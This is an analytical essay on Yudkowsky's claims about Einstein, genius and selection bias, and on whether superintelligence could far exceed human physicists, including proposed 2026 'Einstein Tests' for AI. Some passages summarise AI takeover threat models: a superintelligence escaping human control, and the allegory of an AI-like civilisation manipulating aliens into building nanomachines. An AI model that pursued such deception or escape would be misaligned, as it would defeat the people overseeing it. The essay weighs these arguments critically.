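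The way people are selected for such samples could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose half of all scientists start brilliantly, half do great work later, and the two are unrelated. Out of 100 scientists, 25 do both, 25 only start brilliantly, 25 only do great work later, and 25 do neither. A committee shortlists everyone who has done at least one of the two. Half of the brilliant starters on the shortlist did great work later, but all of the slow starters did, because that was their only way onto it. Among those shortlisted, a brilliant start therefore looks like a handicap, even though it had no effect on later work.

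The epidemiologist Michel Nivard raised this objection within days. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes him calling the negative slope "the mechanical consequence of selection". *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a paper on the same problem, reports that simulations and long-term data from chess and athletics support his objection. Güllich and colleagues consider two other statistical explanations for their results and reply that neither fits a relationship that turns negative. That doesn't answer Nivard, because the selection he describes can turn a positive relationship negative. Still, selection may not explain the whole result, and some laureates may really have gained from a slow start.

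Studying only experts can also hide the value of ability. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* describes how some researchers found little connection between ability and skill among experts and concluded that ability plays no part in becoming an expert. Critics replied that a sample of experts leaves out most of the population, and so most of the variation in ability. Likewise, a study finding that *g* barely separated leading physicists would reveal little about how much *g* they had needed to get there.

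We can't learn much about Einstein from either body of research, because both report averages and neither measures how well people choose their problems. The review covers the 28 years before each laureate's prize. For Einstein, who won the 1921 prize, that period would start when he was fourteen. The university announcement, RPTU's *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?*, mentions his violin as an example of the varied interests that Güllich recommends for young people. Einstein loved the violin, but nobody has shown that it helped him with physics.

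### Yudkowsky on his own limits

In September 2008, four months after the essay, Yudkowsky compared his own talent with other people's in *The Level Above Mine*. It begins with a friend who has been reading E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote a much-admired textbook on Bayesian probability. The friend compares Jaynes to "a thousand-year-old vampire", because vampires in fantasy stories grow stronger with age. Yudkowsky asks whether he gives the same impression, and the friend awkwardly says no. Later Yudkowsky asks a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, to name anyone who seems to have substantially more native intelligence than Yudkowsky himself. Herreshoff thinks for a moment and names the mathematician John Conway.

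Yudkowsky considers explanations that don't require Conway to be smarter overall. Conway may have mastered his subjects more thoroughly, or his mind may be specialized for mathematics. But Yudkowsky also admits that he may be "strictly dumber than Conway", and that his native talent may not be enough for what he wants to do. He says he writes partly for some younger reader who might overtake him. He rejects the usual consolation that a less brilliant person can still do important things in a chosen field, saying "that's not how it works".

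That refusal is hard to reconcile with the essay. In May, Yudkowsky treated brilliance as common enough that the choice of problem and years of persistence decided the outcome. In September, he wrote that a young Conway who learned the basics might "blaze right past" somebody who had chosen the problem and worked on it for years. Both could be true if making AI safe takes more ability than relativity did, and Yudkowsky says his subject is harder than Jaynes's. But the essay presents its claim as general.

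Two days later, after describing in *Competent Elites* how able he had found the successful executives and investors he had met, Yudkowsky was blunter about other people. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, he recalls an eager volunteer for his work on safe AI. He had trouble explaining to the volunteer "that he didn't have a hope". The volunteer answered that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry wasn't intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would have little luck finding anyone.

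This doesn't contradict the essay outright, since Yudkowsky concedes there that not everyone has the potential to be Einstein. But the story shows that this concession excludes a chemistry graduate, and presumably most people who would ever read the essay. The way Yudkowsky says he judges ability also fits awkwardly with his complaint in the essay about people who asked to see his aura of destiny. He tells readers to look at the websites of leading AI researchers and get a sense of a formidable mind, judging by "the way they talk" and not by what they have accomplished. He adds that only people of sufficient ability can see the difference. He could answer that formidability is a sign of present ability, while an aura is supposed to be a sign of future greatness, but the two must have looked much alike to the volunteer.

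One reader replied that most progress comes from small improvements, so fifty people who could barely earn a master's in chemistry would be worth more than one genius. Another answered that good programmers and mathematicians can be many times as productive as weak ones. Yudkowsky accepts that many ordinary researchers might build a powerful AI by pooling partial successes, but he thinks they would have little control over it.

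### Permission to try

The essay's argument is much easier to defend for problems that don't need a genius. In *Learned Blankness* (2011), Anna Salamon describes asking a friend who was "good with mechanical things" to look at her broken dishwasher. He said the drain was clogged and, when she asked how he knew, pointed to the backed-up water. She could have worked that out, but she had already classed the dishwasher as something she didn't understand, and she believed other people knew a magical "way mechanical things work". She calls this learned blankness, after learned helplessness, the psychologist Martin Seligman's term for learning to act as though one were helpless.

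Salamon blames habit, the fear of looking incompetent, and the wish to avoid quarrelling with a boss or spouse who dislikes being contradicted. She suggests setting a timer for ten minutes and writing down as many questions about the subject as possible. She doesn't object to calling a plumber, as long as people keep their own impressions too. One commenter spent half an hour trying to fix a toilet before discovering that a flatmate had turned the water off, but thought the time was partly well spent, because the water supply would be one of the first things to check next time. None of this shows that more people could do what Einstein did, because nearly everyone can clear a clogged drain, and only the false belief that it took a special knack had stopped Salamon.

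*Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017) returns to people who want to do something extraordinary. Yudkowsky published this dialogue as a supplement to his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which is about when an individual can expect to do better than a society's experts and institutions. In the dialogue, set in 2010, a younger Yudkowsky is writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction meant to let readers feel what it is like to think rationally. A passer-by called Pat Modesto keeps asking what makes him think it will work. A masked stranger, plainly Yudkowsky from 2014, then tells them that the story has become the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on its website, and has drawn a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad to workshops at Yudkowsky's research institute. When asked for the probability of doing at least that well, the younger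 Yudkowsky says about 10%. Pat says 0.1%, which he thinks is extremely generous.

Pat is using a base rate, the frequency of success among similar attempts. A story picked at random would have one chance in 500,000 of becoming the most reviewed, so Pat has already allowed for an author 500 times as likely to succeed as the average one. Yudkowsky puts his chance a hundred times higher still. He argues that hardly any authors make a serious effort to write rational characters, so he has much less competition than the number of stories suggests. This is reasonable, and it also applies to the one-in-a-billion calculation, since a feat can be rare because few people attempt it.

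The story's success favours the 10% estimate over the 0.1% estimate by a hundred to one, by the arithmetic of *Einstein's Arrogance*. But Yudkowsky began writing the dialogue in 2014, when he already knew how well the story had done. He also chose which project to discuss and what estimate his younger self would give. Someone who rightly gives each of ten ventures a 10% chance should expect about nine to fail. A fair test would count all of Yudkowsky's ventures, including the non-fiction book that his younger self says is going very slowly.

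Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, attempted something like that count in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and that the older beliefs had turned out wrong. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had chosen his examples selectively. After the discussion, he conceded that he should have either dropped his conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky's estimates or defended it more fully. One critic replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided making big claims. Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually original thinker without giving unusually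 reliable probabilities.

That distinction matters for *Hero Licensing*, where Pat's doubts about the forecast come across as doubts about whether Yudkowsky should be writing at all. A person can be right to attempt something with a 0.1% chance of success, if the prize is large and failure would do little harm, and still be wrong to estimate the chance at 10%. Yudkowsky had long expected hostility to ambition. *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, an earlier criticism on LessWrong, objects to a passage in which he imagines people snarling at a would-be reformer, "Do you think to set yourself above us?" Some people do react that way, but a writer who expects this may also mistake a fair question about the odds for hostility.

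In *The Parable of the Talents* (2015), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander worries about people who try hard and still can't succeed. He recalls winning praise for English, which came easily to him, while struggling at maths however hard he worked. His younger brother also far surpassed him at the piano. Alexander argues that people who attribute success to effort end up blaming themselves for what they can't do, and that accepting innate limits can be a relief. He doesn't show where anyone's limits are, though, and someone who accepts them too early may never find out.

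Under *Above-Average AI Scientists*, a reader from Lithuania asked whether it was worth a "totally average student" learning Bayesian reasoning. One reply said that wanting to become more rational already showed the student was not average. Another called this "a dangerous and self-reinforcing thought", whether or not it was true. A third said that the student could make considerable progress before needing the mathematics, but should learn the basic arithmetic unless it proved incredibly difficult.

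## Einstein as a measuring point in arguments about superhuman AI

Yudkowsky argues that machines could one day think far better than any human. That is hard to picture for anyone who thinks Einstein's intelligence is the highest possible, which gave Yudkowsky another reason to want people to stop revering Einstein. If Einstein was a clever primate who worked for years on a good problem, with a brain built from the same parts as everyone else's, much greater intelligence may be possible. But knowing that the best human brain has ordinary parts doesn't tell us how much more intelligent a better-built mind could be, or what it would gain from that extra intelligence.

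### Two scales of intelligence

*My Childhood Role Model*, published a week before the essay, describes two diagrams from Yudkowsky's lectures. The first shows intelligence as people encounter it in everyday life, on a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. The second is meant to cover possible minds in general. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near its left end, the last two side by side, and the line continues far to the right. Yudkowsky bases the spacing on anatomy. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so any genetic differences between them are "engine tweaks", while a chimp's brain differs much more from both.

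When Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the second diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, he objected, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky, who had admired Hofstadter since childhood, was speechless. Yudkowsky reserved the right-hand side for things like a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet. He admits that these examples come from science fiction and that generalizing from fiction is a fallacy. More seriously, he argues that evolution shaped human brains for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat. They need full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers, so he considers them poorly suited to physics and compares Einstein's success to building the fastest car ever made out of Jello.

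Hofstadter and Yudkowsky could both be right, because they may have been ranking different things. Yudkowsky's second scale measures differences in how brains are built, while Hofstadter was perhaps thinking of what those brains achieve. Measured by contributions to physics, Einstein is far ahead of nearly everybody, and the village idiot and the chimpanzee are both at zero.

A reader later asked how such a tiny gap fits with Yudkowsky's talk of levels above his own, as when he compared himself with Conway. One answer is that small differences near the top have large effects. To use invented figures, suppose a problem takes 50 steps, all of which must be right. Someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will solve it about once in 200 attempts, while someone who is right 99% of the time will solve it in about three attempts out of five. At 99.9% the success rate is 95%, so further accuracy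 would add little. But on a problem with 1,000 steps, the 99% thinker succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts and the 99.9% thinker more than a third of the time.

This reconciles the two statements, but it makes the diagram less useful as an argument about AI. If a short distance in brain design can separate a genius from everyone else, we can't predict from distance alone what a mind further to the right would achieve. That depends on how many valuable problems are like the one with 1,000 steps, and on whether solving them takes mainly thought or also things that thought can't supply.

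### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's boldest claim about how far intelligence could exceed Einstein's comes from *That Alien Message*, a story he had published a day earlier. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second, and in about seven weeks they send some 4.2 million bits that form a single picture of another universe. The next picture comes ten years later. Physicists study each one for the whole decade, and after two pictures they have a promising theory of the other universe's physics. They have to make a major change to it after the third, and by the fifth their predictions are nearly perfect. The senders are slow and rather dim aliens. The humans get access to the aliens' internet, read their physics papers, and trick one of them into mixing the ingredients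 for nanomachines. All this takes three alien days, or half a billion human years.

In the story, the humans stand for an AI and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky explains in *My Childhood Role Model* that he used a whole civilization because readers would otherwise have pictured "a ghost in a box" that couldn't interpret a webcam image unless someone had told it how. He concludes from the story that Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might rank the theory below Newton's. It might guess general relativity from the first frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass.

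At 30 frames a second, the first frame gives the apple's position, the second adds an estimate of its speed, and the third allows one estimate of its acceleration. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the distances the apple has fallen and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, then

*x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁ = g × (1/30 s)² ≈ 11 mm*

With pixels a millimetre wide, the camera could measure this to within perhaps a tenth. General relativity predicts effects here that Newton's theory does not, but they are extremely small. For example, a clock one metre above another should run faster by about 1 part in 10¹⁶. In the fifteenth of a second that the three frames span, the clocks would drift apart by about seven billionths of a billionth of a second.

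A webcam can't detect anything like that, so the frames are equally likely under both theories. In the terms of *Einstein's Arrogance*, they supply zero bits of evidence for Einstein over Newton. The claim therefore depends on which theories the mind already finds simple. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, a formal method that includes every hypothesis a computer could compute and gives simpler ones more weight. General relativity would be among them, but so would endless others, so its inclusion means little unless it also ranks near the top.

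A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), which argues that the mind wouldn't even work out Newton's law of gravity. Under that law, masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction moves each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (The post's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but both distances are too small for a webcam to detect.) A gentle breeze pushes much harder. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

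To explain the fall by attraction, the mind would have to assume an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. titotal suggests it would be simpler to suppose that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. That example helps Yudkowsky's case a little, because the likeness between gravity and acceleration was Einstein's starting point in 1907. But Einstein still needed eight years, other people's mathematics and the rest of physics to get from there to his equations. titotal also tricks readers with the post's pictures of an apple and some grass, which are computer graphics made by programs that use neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

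Defenders can point out that Yudkowsky put general relativity on the list but not at the top. One defender also argued that if a particle with spin 2 carries gravity, quantum field theory practically requires weak gravity to look like general relativity. A mind that had already worked out quantum theory might therefore find Einstein's equations natural. A sceptic answered that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, and that anyone programming a falling apple would use it.

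The argument from quantum theory is the better defence, and it resembles Einstein's use of the other laws of physics for guidance. But the mind has to get those laws from another source, because three frames of an apple don't contain them. A reader of the original story made a similar point about its humans, who could analyse the signals only because they had grown up in a rich world of their own. Even with that background, the humans learned most of what they needed to act in the aliens' world by reading about the aliens' experiments.

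### Whether superintelligence is magic again

"Intelligence is not magic," titotal concludes. *Einstein's Superpowers* says much the same about Einstein, but critics suspect that Yudkowsky treats the intelligence of future machines as magic. By the essay's own standard, anyone who claims that a superintelligence would escape human control because it is intelligent must also explain how it would do so.

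In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, argue that superhuman AI is dangerous. In the first chapter, they call intelligence "Humanity's Special Power" and treat it as skill at "predicting" what will happen and "steering" events towards a chosen outcome. Humans came to dominate other animals by being better at both, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a machine that is much better still to dominate humans. They don't claim to know how it would do so, and compare people today to Aztecs who saw Spanish ships arrive and could not have guessed that the strangers carried guns.

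This is a fair answer up to a point. Anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat them at chess without being able to name the winning move. But that prediction relies on a record of past games, and there is no such record of contests with superintelligences. The Aztecs are also an awkward example, because the Spanish had guns, steel, local allies and smallpox, not better brains.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would explain the conquest in much the same way. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject placing species on a single line of intelligence. They argue that power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", is what matters, and that "intelligence is not the property at stake". People today have far more power than people in ancient times, with much the same brains, because they have more knowledge and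 better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI as another such tool, so an AI would face humans who also have AI. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that a place on Yudkowsky's diagram can't be converted into an amount of power. But their definition doesn't ensure that humans keep the power, and a machine that could plan and act for itself might gather knowledge and tools as people have. Much therefore depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, money and time. The claim about the falling apple requires thinking to replace nearly all of them, and the charge of magic is fair there. The charge is much weaker against the rest of *That Alien Message*, where the advantage comes from many able minds that work very fast and can read what others have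 found. Even titotal grants that no real AI would have as little data as the one watching the apple.

### A machine with the physics of 1911

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *DeepMind CEO*, a South Korean news report, quotes him as saying that a system that could do this would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Hassabis uses Einstein to mark the upper end of the human range. On Yudkowsky's second scale, a machine that passed the test would only have reached the crowded part on the left.

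In May 2026 David Benrimoh of McGill University and four colleagues published a more detailed version, which they call the Einstein Test. A committee would choose a historical breakthrough without telling the AI's makers which one, and give the machine everything known before it. Experts would act as research assistants, supplying the results the machine requested from experiments that were possible at the time and having any new experiments it designed carried out. This addresses titotal's complaint, because the machine could ask for more evidence than a falling apple. The test ends when the machine solves the problem, gives up, or asserts a wrong answer, so Einstein would probably have failed in 1913, when he published the incorrect *Entwurf* theory.

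Hassabis's cutoff also makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had already published his idea about gravity and acceleration by 1911, so the machine could begin with his best clue.

A modern model can't simply take the test, because it has read about relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling such a model to forget everything after a certain date doesn't work reliably. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) illustrates the problem with a 20-billion-parameter model that had to say which of two rival theories really reinterpreted the facts, as Einstein's relativity did and Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory did not. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the usual names and 48% when they were disguised, while guessing would give 50%. Even with the names disguised, it got relativity right every time, because the algebra revealed which theory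 it was.

Some researchers have therefore built models from old texts alone. The Chinese newspaper report *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one on writing from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of Einstein's thought experiment about a falling lift. One answer suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but the model mostly imitated the language of old physics without making sense of the problem.

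*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model with a cutoff at the end of 1930, too late to test whether it could discover general relativity. The model also knows about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany, because later material got into its training texts. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on more strictly filtered texts, but Royal Society papers make up only 0.13% of them, and nearly everything is in English, while Einstein wrote in German. This model scored 28% on a set of hard school science questions, most with four possible answers, while a smaller modern model scored 52%. A model that barely beats guessing at school science had no chance of finding general relativity, so these failures are very little evidence of what a strong model could do with the same books.

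Tom Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, thinks the obstacle is deeper. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that language models are good at induction, which finds general rules in many examples, and increasingly good at deduction, which works out what follows from given premises. Relativity needed abduction, the invention of a new explanation. Einstein had too little data on gravity to find his theory by induction, and he couldn't deduce his premises. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly do the deductive work if somebody gave it Einstein's assumptions.

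In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky also starts from the shortage of data but draws a different lesson. He thinks Einstein learned from the other laws of physics what kind of law to expect, and a machine might do the same. Zahavy's argument shows that data on gravity alone weren't enough, but it doesn't rule out induction from physics as a whole. The writer Ian Leslie discussed Zahavy's argument in his newsletter *The Ruffian* in August 2026. He added that great scientists often had deep convictions about how the world must be, such as Einstein's belief in its unity, and that these worked "like search heuristics", or rules of thumb. Nothing obvious prevents a machine from having such heuristics.

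Present systems don't seem to do this well by themselves. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law. According to Zhang, the model learned something from them but produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each. It had far more data than three frames of an apple. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, and gives examples by humans and by AI. It places general relativity among the new frameworks, for which the AI entry is a question mark.

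The best models can still do well on physics questions. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that physicists from Yale and elsewhere rechecked 250 test answers that graders had marked wrong, and found only 12 real physics errors. After the physicists corrected the flawed questions, the best models' scores rose to as high as 94%.

AI has gone further in mathematics. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions and didn't just search by brute force. He noted, though, that it still combined ideas already in the literature. In autumn 2026 AI solved several more famous open problems.

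These proofs are strong evidence against a scale that ends with the greatest human geniuses, at least in mathematics. They don't show how far beyond Einstein the line runs, because a machine may succeed by making far more attempts than any person could, and because a system can be better than everyone at proofs but worse than a good physicist at choosing experiments. That unevenness fits Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about a single line better than it fits either of Yudkowsky's diagrams.

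Success in mathematics also doesn't automatically carry over to physics. Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, argues that AI can't solve physics the way it has solved mathematical problems. The two fields do differ, though "cannot" may be too strong after such a year. A computer can check a proof line by line, but physicists had to test general relativity against observations of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing near the Sun. Erdős had also stated his conjecture about 80 years before a machine disproved it, whereas nobody had given Einstein the problem of removing absolute acceleration from the laws of physics.
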